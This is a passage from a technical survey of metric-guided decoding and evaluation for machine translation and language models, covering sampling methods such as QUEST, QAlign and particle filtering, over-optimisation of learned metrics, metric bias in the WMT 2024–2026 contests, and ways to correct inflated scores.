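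The Gibbs distribution, which weights each text by exp(score/β), can put almost all its probability on nonsense, even if the metric scores every nonsensical string at zero. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ strings of 20 words, nearly all of them nonsense, but on a score from 0 to 1 with β = 0.05, the best text can be at most 485 million times as likely as the worst. A short run of QUEST does not reach this distribution, because the language model writes every proposal.

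### Adding the language model's probability

The remedy is to multiply the target by p(y), the probability that the language model gives the translation:

π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Implausible text now needs a much higher score to compete. The acceptance rule also becomes simpler. In the example, the new target multiplies the acceptance ratio by 0.20/0.10, which cancels the middle factor, so the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.66. In general the rule is

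min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × length of y / length of y′).

The program no longer needs the model's probabilities, only its text, so the method also works with commercial models that do not reveal them.

The same distribution solves a standard problem in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model p:

average of r(y)/β − KL(π ‖ p).

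If π\* is the target above and Z its normalising sum, this expression equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* maximises the expression. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes two limits of this solution. With no weight on the reward, it is the original model, and as the weight grows without limit, it becomes plain maximisation over the texts that the model can produce. Training approximates π\* with one new model for all sources, whereas QUEST can approximate it for each source separately without changing the model.

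For BLEURT, the language-model term would help most against universal translations. The hotel sentence that Yan and colleagues found scored about 0.16 above the average ordinary translation. At β = 0.05, that lead makes a text about 25 times as likely, but the tiny probability a translation model gives a hotel review would easily outweigh this. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 9 million, and the low probability is much less certain to outweigh it.

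### QUEST's results

Faria and colleagues used COMETKiwi-XL, a large version of COMETKiwi, as the objective metric and xCOMET-XL as the held-out metric. They translated the 2023 WMT test sets between English and German and between English and Russian, in both directions, with two 7-billion-parameter models, Tower-7B and ALMA-7B. QUEST ran for 128 steps at each of seven values of β from 0.01 to 1. For comparison, they drew 128 ordinary samples from the same models at nine sampling temperatures. They compared the average quality of each set of translations with its diversity, which they measured by how few words the translations shared.

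QUEST offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity in six of the eight combinations of model and translation direction, with gains of up to 2 xCOMET points between English and Russian. It also did better on four more language pairs with ALMA-7B.

German–English was the exception. QUEST's translations scored higher than the ordinary samples on COMETKiwi-XL but lower on xCOMET-XL, mainly for longer texts. Faria and colleagues suggest that long texts may need more than 128 steps, or that COMETKiwi-XL may be unreliable on them because it was trained on shorter ones. They think the second explanation is more likely, because COMETKiwi-XL scores rose at every length. Too few steps would have limited those scores too. This looks like over-optimisation, which QUEST was designed to avoid.

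Ordinary sampling is also a weak baseline because it doesn't use the metric. The results therefore show that COMETKiwi-XL contains useful information, but not that sampling in proportion to it is better than maximising it. Showing that would require a comparison with best-of-n or MBR decoding, which the experiment didn't include. There were also no human ratings, and xCOMET belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi, so the gains in xCOMET scores are weak evidence.

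QUEST took about six hours for 2,000 source texts on one GPU, compared with one hour for ordinary sampling. By the paper's formulas, it generates about half as many tokens, but it is slower because its steps must run one after another and a large metric has to score the result of each one.

A Metropolis–Hastings run can also get stuck. At low β, QUEST rejected most proposals, and the changes it accepted were mostly near the end of the sentence. An error near the beginning can remain for a long time, because removing it means rewriting everything that follows.

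The language-model term made little difference in a comparison on English–Russian with Tower-7B. Quality was similar whether or not the target included the term, and translations were slightly more diverse without it. This is unsurprising because runs of 128 steps have little chance of reaching nonsensical text.

### Whether sampling avoids gaming the metric

The five invented drafts from the discussion of hill climbing, where the metric badly overrates draft E, can be used to compare sampling targets. Suppose the language model gives E a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other four. The table shows how often sampling from each target would return E, and the average true quality of the samples.

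| β | E, metric alone | Quality | E, with language model | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric ignored | 20% | 0.62 | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 0.56 | 0.3% | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.37 | 2% | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | over 99% | 0.30 | 99% | 0.31 |

With the metric alone, E is the most common result at every β, and any use of the metric makes the output worse than picking a draft at random. Adding the language-model term corrects this at moderate values of β, but at β = 0.01 the metric's score outweighs it. Khalaf and colleagues call the setting beyond which true quality falls while the metric's score keeps rising the "hacking threshold". With the language-model term, the threshold in this example is β ≈ 0.045.

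The term cannot help with mistakes that the language model often makes. Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET gives only a small penalty for a wrong digit. With β at 0.05, that penalty would leave the faulty translation 62 per cent as likely as the correct one, if the language model gave both the same probability. A translation with a misspelt noun would be 0.5 per cent as likely. Faria and colleagues warn that sampling might make wrong numbers and names more common.

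Sampling in proportion to the metric does not filter out its errors either. In the normal model of score and quality, sampling with the language-model term raises the average score by 1/β and expected quality by r/β, both measured in standard deviations. At r = 0.39 and β = 0.4, the gains are 2.5 and 0.98, almost the same as those from choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates.

Sampling differs from maximising mainly in the effect of extra computation. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) show that, if the scores are normally distributed, best-of-n behaves roughly like sampling with a β that shrinks as n grows. By their formula, β is 0.42 standard deviations for 100 candidates and 0.27 for 10,000. More candidates therefore push the output further towards texts that the metric scores highly. When β is fixed, a longer run only brings the samples closer to a distribution that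 the developer has already chosen.

Sampling from the chosen distribution helps only if that distribution is a good one. In the earlier example, a serious flaw affects one candidate in 1,000 and raises the score by 5 standard deviations. At β = 0.4, the extra score multiplies a flawed text's probability by exp(12.5), or about 268,000, so flawed texts make up more than 99 per cent of the target distribution. By contrast, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is flawed at most one time in ten. A short Metropolis–Hastings run would probably never reach a flawed text, but a longer one would reach one and then rarely leave it. Quality would therefore fall as the run got longer, even though the algorithm was working as intended.

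### Tests on problems with known answers

Faria and Smith tested for over-optimisation directly. Their program, QAlign, answers questions using QUEST's proposals and the simplified acceptance rule, with a reward model as the metric. Most of the questions have a known answer, so they could measure accuracy instead of relying on human ratings.

One experiment compared QAlign with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a reward model trained for the task and up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Best-of-n was ahead at first, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. With a general-purpose reward model, best-of-n worsened even sooner. The next table gives accuracy with that reward model and 1,024 solutions per question. IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the average also covers three other sets.

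| Method | MATH500 | IFEval | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 49.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Majority vote weighted by reward | 53.0 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 75.4 | 67.1 |

QAlign takes a vote among the answers in its run, whereas best-of-n returns a single answer. For IFEval, where answers are free text, MBR decoding with ROUGE replaces the vote. Voting without a reward model beats best-of-n by 8.8 points, so much of QAlign's 13.6-point lead may come from voting rather than from how it draws its samples.

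The weighted vote is a fairer comparison because it targets the same distribution using independent samples. QAlign beats it by 7.9 points on average, but most of that comes from IFEval, and the lead on the other four sets is about 3.3 points. These are still the best results here for sampling. They show that accuracy can keep rising over a range of computation where best-of-n gets worse, though it might still fall in longer runs or with a different reward model.

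### Particle methods

Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo, applies the same idea while the text is incomplete. The program keeps a group of partial answers, or particles, and extends each by one step. A reward model scores them, and the program randomly draws a new group of the same size, with replacement, based on these scores. High-scoring particles tend to get several copies and low-scoring ones to disappear.

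Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, propose this kind of sampling to replace reward-guided search. They argue that the highest-scoring answer is very sensitive to errors in the reward model, while the broad range of probable answers is less so. The table gives the accuracy they report for each method on MATH500, with 64 generated answers for every method except the first.

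| Language model | Single answer | Best-of-n | Tree search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The gains are large for the weaker models, but Puri and colleagues did not separately measure reward hacking, their term for over-optimisation. Best-of-n uses the reward model only on finished answers, while particle filtering uses it throughout generation. Particle filtering's lead could therefore come equally well from this earlier guidance or from greater resistance to the reward model's errors.

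Four of the same researchers later found that flawed rewards also cause problems for particle filtering. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported that the reward model's scores for partial answers were consistently higher than the estimated chance that each would end in a correct solution. A few particles with inflated early scores then crowd out the rest, and the group ends up following a wrong line of reasoning.

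When too few particles hold most of the weight in particle filtering, one remedy is to raise the temperature of the random draw. On 128 MATH500 problems with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary particle filtering solved 60.2 per cent, beam search 62.5 per cent and particle filtering with this change 66.4 per cent. Ordinary particle filtering solved only three fewer problems than beam search, but the result gives no sign that random selection alone protects against a bad reward model.

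*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines particles with Metropolis–Hastings steps that rewrite low-scoring particles and look ahead to how they might continue. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 60.9 per cent for best-of-n. Both the reward and the final evaluation came mainly from running unit tests, so they had little room to diverge. When the researchers increased the computation, they ranked the best-of-n candidates by the language model's probability instead of the reward. The experiment therefore shows that the search works when the objective is nearly correct, but it does not test reward hacking.

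### Choosing β

The theory does not settle whether sampling is better than taking the top score. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large, and offer a method based on rejection sampling whose guaranteed performance does not decline with more candidates. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-n, if the developer tunes it properly, is optimal when methods are judged by how often their answers win pairwise comparisons. Tuning n is much like choosing β. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that true reward falls further from the ideal as the reward model's errors grow and the penalty for leaving the original model shrinks, so a less accurate metric needs a higher β.

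Faria and Smith chose β so that QAlign accepted about half of its proposals on a small set of training problems. This acceptance rate keeps the program from getting stuck on one output, but it doesn't show whether the metric is right.

Wang and colleagues instead use true ratings to set the weights on the language model and the reward model. They draw several candidates for each of a small number of prompts, obtain a true rating for every candidate, and choose the weights that give the selected candidates the highest average rating. The reward model's weight can be negative if that model tends to score worse answers higher. They report that this made selection more robust on visual questions and mathematics problems.

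For translation, the true ratings would have to come from people, and a small sample can miss rare errors. With 16 candidates for each of 50 source texts, a flaw that affects one candidate in 1,000 would have a 45 per cent chance of never appearing. Calibration could then yield a β at which the flaw dominates the output.

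## Human judgements of metric-optimised translations

People have judged only a small share of the metric-optimised translations described so far. Translators in Freitag and colleagues' study found fewer errors in the translations selected with BLEURT from a large model's samples, and raters in the LLMRefine study preferred the output of annealing to that of hill climbing. Most other claims of improvement depend on a held-out metric, which can stand in for human raters only if it doesn't share the objective metric's mistakes.

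### One metric or several, with human raters

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 candidate translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used metrics including BLEURT, COMET and MetricX to choose among them. They then compared the metrics' scores for the chosen translations with human ratings.

Neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected with them, as the winner's curse predicts. They also overestimated translations selected with a different neural metric. Kovacs and colleagues call this overestimation metric bias. If a system selects translations with BLEURT and their COMET scores improve, some of that improvement may not be real.

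Their remedy is to select translations with an ensemble of several metrics, and human raters judged the ensemble's choices better than those of a single metric. Jon and Bojar's earlier results also favoured combined objectives, but their evidence came mostly from other metrics.

Metrics use different scales, so an ensemble needs a way to combine their scores. One simple solution is to rank the candidates under each metric and average the ranks. A candidate ranked 1st by one metric and 40th by three others has an average rank of about 30, so it loses to a candidate ranked 5th by all four.

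An earlier human comparison shows how a metric can favour translations that it was used to select. In *RMBR* (2022), three annotators ranked four translations of each of 500 German–English sentences, with the reranked versions coming from 30 beam-search candidates. The annotators preferred the translations chosen by MBR with COMET. BLEU and COMET also scored these highest, but BLEURT, which had been used to select one of the competing sets, did not. A developer relying on BLEURT would have rejected the method that the annotators preferred. COMET's agreement with the annotators is also weak evidence of its reliability, because it was used to choose the winning translations.

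### Why a related metric repeats the mistake

If two metrics are trained on ratings from people who rarely noticed wrong dates, their errors will be correlated. A search with one metric may therefore return a fluent sentence with the wrong year, and the other metric will probably score it highly too.

The earlier model, in which a score is true quality plus an error, gives an idea of the size of the problem. Let both metrics have a correlation of 0.39 with quality, and let a program use one of them to choose the best of 100 candidates. If ρ is the correlation between the two metrics' errors and v is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of quality (5.57 in this case), then

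gain on the held-out metric = true gain × (1 + ρv).

The table gives every gain in standard deviations of true quality. The objective metric itself would show a gain of 6.43.

| Correlation between errors | Gain on held-out metric | True gain | True gain when selecting by the average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.70 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 | 4.79 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 6.43 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

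If the held-out metric's errors are independent of the optimised metric's, the gain it measures is correct on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the measured gain is nearly five times the true gain.

The last column shows why an ensemble helps, and why it helps less when its members are alike. Kamigaito and colleagues, for example, average copies of a single metric trained from different random starting points. This should cancel errors due to chance in training, but all the copies will still have the errors caused by gaps in their shared training data.

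*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.75 between BLEURT and COMET scores on individual translations. In this model, that implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the two metrics' errors, so 0.7 may be a realistic value. The reported 0.75 was not restricted to competing candidates for one sentence, where the correlation could be quite different.

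### Metric interference in data selection and decoding

Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for building a system with one metric and evaluating it with the same or a related metric. They studied two common cases.

In the milder case, the metric is used to select training data. The researchers trained copies of Gemma, a small language model, on 80,000 translated examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples either at random or by taking those that COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scored highest without a reference. On English–Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored best on that metric. But compared with random selection, selecting with COMETKiwi also improved scores on every other metric, including BLEU, which rose from 21.7 to 26.2. The improvement therefore looks real, though we can't tell from these scores which metric selects best.

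The other case was MBR decoding with the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a language model built for translation. The program chose from 20 candidates per source text. These are the English–Chinese results on the 2023 WMT test set. Lower scores are better only for MetricX.

| Selection | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 44.46 |
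| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 39.14 |

For one of the study's four language pairs, COMET and BLEURT scores each rose when that metric was used to select translations and fell slightly when the other was used. For the other three pairs, the scores from all the neural metrics moved in the same direction, which could be due to better translations or to errors the metrics share.

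When two systems differ by more than one COMET point, people prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90 per cent of the time, according to earlier research that Pombal and colleagues cite. They warn that this figure is probably too high when COMET is used to choose the translations.

To see what had changed, they compared two kinds of improvement on individual texts. The first was replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, which involves no metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70 per cent of the texts. The second was COMET-based MBR, where the two metrics agreed on about 63 per cent of the texts, and COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly a third. COMET tended to be higher even where chrF had not changed. Selection with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in a similar way, but less.

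Disagreement with chrF, like a fall in BLEU, is weak evidence by itself. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with human scores from the 2024 WMT contest. They compared Tower-v2, whose translations COMET had selected, with four competitors, and then compared GPT-4 with the same four. The relation between COMET's scores and human scores was distorted for Tower in the same way. GPT-4 and Tower differ in much more than decoding, so this result supports, but doesn't prove, the explanation that selecting translations with COMET caused the distortion.

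Language models used as judges had the same problem. The researchers ran MBR on Chinese–English translation with Prometheus 2, a general-purpose judge, and InstructScore, which explains the errors it finds. Selecting with Prometheus raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. Selecting with InstructScore also raised its own score and lowered COMET. Each judge's score also rose slightly when the other was used for selection, so both may be wrong even when they agree.

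### What happened in the 2024 contest

Teams in the WMT contests often use a metric to help build their systems, and people then rate the translations. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 language pairs and includes translations from the participants, eight large language models and four online translation services. Professional annotators rated the translations using Error Span Annotation (ESA).

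The organisers also published a preliminary automatic ranking based on MetricX and COMETKiwi. The largest version of Tower-v2, which used COMET for MBR decoding, came first in that ranking for all 11 language pairs. According to Pombal and colleagues, the human raters did not rank it first for every pair. For English–Chinese, for example, the raters put GPT-4 first.

Tower's translations were selected using COMET. The automatic ranking used two other metrics, but both were also neural metrics trained to predict human ratings, so this result would be expected if their errors were correlated with COMET's. It does not show that MBR made Tower's translations worse or failed to improve them, because a system can have an inflated metric score and still be among those that people rate highest.

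The contest compares complete systems with different models, training data and decoding methods, so a reranked system's rank can't show which of these was responsible for its result. To isolate the effect of decoding, raters would have had to compare Tower's MBR output with its ordinary output, which the organisers did not have.

### The 2025 ranking and its two kinds of judge

For 2025, Kocmi and colleagues gave equal weight to five automatic scores, three from the trained metrics COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, and two from GPT-4.1 and Command A, large language models that scored the translations without a reference. The organisers hoped the language models would reduce the bias towards reranked systems, but noted that some teams had used the same judging method as a reward in training. They also warned that trained metrics often correlate strongly with one another, so adding more of them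 doesn't necessarily cancel the bias.

The two kinds of evaluator sometimes disagreed sharply. Higher is better in every column of this table except the last, where 1 is the best rank.

| System | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 | Command A | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT, English–Egyptian Arabic | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English–Egyptian Arabic | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 5.6 |
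| Laniqo, English–Czech | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude 4, English–Czech | 0.606 | 0.522 | −7.9 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 8.8 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first or tied for first among 37 systems on all three trained metrics for Egyptian Arabic, but seventh when scored by either of the two language models. Laniqo and Claude 4 have nearly the same combined rank for opposite reasons. Tuning against trained metrics could produce this pattern, but a tendency of language models to give high scores to text written by other language models could too. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

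The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would evaluate. Half of the 32 language pairs had no human evaluation. For the rest, the organisers took the eight highest-scoring systems that met limits on size and openness, then added the highest-scoring remaining systems, usually until the list had 18. Any system outside that list kept its automatic rank as its official result. A good system that the metrics underrated could therefore miss the human evaluation, and a system tuned to the metrics could take its place.

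*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators rated the selected systems using ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two.

### Can the metrics still rank strong translations?

The 2025 ratings also allow a more direct test of metrics as search objectives. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took about 200 source texts for each of two language pairs and randomly selected eight submitted translations of each text. They compared how people, reference-free metrics and language models ranked the eight.

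The language models compared translations in pairs instead of scoring each one alone. They judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because a model may favour whichever translation comes first. A translation's total is its wins minus its losses. In the table, "best found" is how often the evaluator's top-ranked translation also had the highest human score.

| Evaluator | Kendall's tau, English–Chinese | Best found | Kendall's tau, English–Russian | Best found |
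|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.8 | 19.7% | 30.8 | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.4 | 20.2% | 30.6 | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24, largest version | 2.3 | 18.2% | 6.4 | 17.5% |
| COMETKiwi, 2022 version | 1.6 | 15.2% | 2.2 | 11.0% |
| Random choice | 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 12.5% |

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that traditional metrics "completely fail" at this task is slightly too strong. The best of them, a large COMETKiwi, reached a tau of 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian, more than chance would usually produce with this many texts. But picking translations with any of these metrics would improve the results very little.

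The language models' advantage also depends on the measure. A search returns only its first choice, so one relevant measure is how often that choice is the best translation. For Chinese, Gemini picked the best translation 2 percentage points more often than MetricX, a difference well within sampling error. For Russian, the language models picked it about twice as often as MetricX.

Tuning may have contributed to the metrics' poor results. If some of the eight translations came from systems that had used COMETKiwi or MetricX, their scores were inflated before the test. The texts were also whole paragraphs, whereas researchers have mostly established the metrics' reliability on single sentences. The test doesn't show which factor mattered more, and it did not include BLEURT.

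For the 2026 contest, the same team had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each write eight translations in sequence, with instructions to improve on the previous one each time. This resembles LLMRefine's rule of accepting every revision, except that the program picks the best of the eight at the end. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the translations in pairs and then chose between the two models' winners. Pombal and colleagues cite findings that language models tend to favour text from their own family, which makes Gemini a questionable judge for that final choice.

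Evidence for generating translations in sequence is weaker than evidence for pairwise judging. In an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, sequential generation beat independent sampling, but the team selected translations with a large COMETKiwi model and evaluated them with MetricX and COMET, which is closely related to COMETKiwi. Human results for the 2026 entries are due in a findings paper that *Pearmut* (2026) cites as forthcoming.

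### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose to keep the score of the metric that a system used, but correct it. Their method, MintAdjust, assumes that other metrics can predict what COMET would say about a translation that nobody had selected with COMET. It works in three steps:

1. It scores translations from a system that did not use COMET, both with COMET and with chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
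2. It trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four scores.
3. For the translations under evaluation, it replaces COMET's score with the prediction.

If COMET gives a selected translation 0.90 but its other four scores usually accompany a COMET score of 0.84, the method assigns it 0.84. The method needs no human ratings.

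The researchers tested it on the 2024 WMT results, using every pair of systems that included Tower-v2. For each pair, they calculated one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric, each showing how strongly the scores favour one system over the other. The accuracy for that pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. A metric's accuracy therefore falls when it overstates the evidence for one system, as well as when it favours the wrong one. The table gives the average accuracy as a percentage. The last column compares Tower-v2 with the leading commercial language models.

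| Score used | Tower against all systems | Tower against the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 59.58 | 45.56 |
| COMETKiwi | 82.19 | 64.76 |
| xCOMET | 81.99 | 64.76 |
| MetricX | 82.19 | 65.22 |
| COMET, which selected Tower's output | 82.77 | 67.75 |
| MintAdjust | 82.78 | 68.46 |

The correction made almost no difference over all the systems and improved accuracy by 0.7 points against the strongest ones. More importantly, switching from COMET to xCOMET, MetricX or COMETKiwi would not have helped, since all three were slightly less accurate than COMET, the metric used for selection. The usual advice to evaluate with a different metric fails here, as expected if the metrics share most of their errors.

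A later variant of the random forest, trained on the translations of all the other systems and using only metrics that need a reference, raised accuracy over all systems to 86.56. But the researchers tried 18 versions on the same contest data, so the best one probably benefited from luck. A plain average of the same metrics, rescaled separately for each text, reached 84.57, so a good part of the gain may come from combining the right metrics.

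MintAdjust also cannot correct for an error that none of the other metrics penalises, whichever regression method it uses. If they all give a high score to a sentence with a wrong date, for example, the COMET score predicted from them will be high too. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the other metrics are also biased, and hope that using several will dilute the bias. In their tests, chrF, the metric least like COMET, was also by far the least accurate.

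### What a sound check requires

The most useful test is a blind human comparison of two outputs from the same translation model, one produced with the metric and one without it. Tower's rank in 2024 couldn't show what MBR had contributed because the organisers had only the MBR output. To test acceptance rules, the two outputs should come from hill climbing and annealing with the same proposals.

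A researcher also needs about 500 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a preference as large as the one LLMRefine's raters showed for annealing over hill climbing. Shu and colleagues' test of BLEURT training had 50 comparisons per language pair, so it could have missed a fairly large effect.

With a limited budget, it makes sense to have raters judge proportionally more of the texts on which the metrics disagree. In Pombal and colleagues' comparison of COMET and chrF, these were about a third of the texts. But some of the texts should be a random sample, because disagreements will not reveal errors that the metrics share, and Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics overrate one another's choices. A random sample also avoids the problem in the 2025 contest, where the automatic scores determined what people would read.

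Automatic checks are still useful for screening if they are varied. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one version of COMETKiwi only to select translations, then evaluated them against references with BLEU, chrF++, MetricX, xCOMET and Remedy, another learned metric. The researchers added human ESA ratings for English–Japanese, one of their seven language pairs. This design is better than relying on a single held-out metric, although xCOMET is related to COMETKiwi and the other six pairs had no human check. A language model used as an evaluator should come from a different family than the model that wrote the translations, and the developer should not have used it as a reward.

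Raters also need to see the source, because without it they would miss the same wrong numbers that COMET barely penalises.
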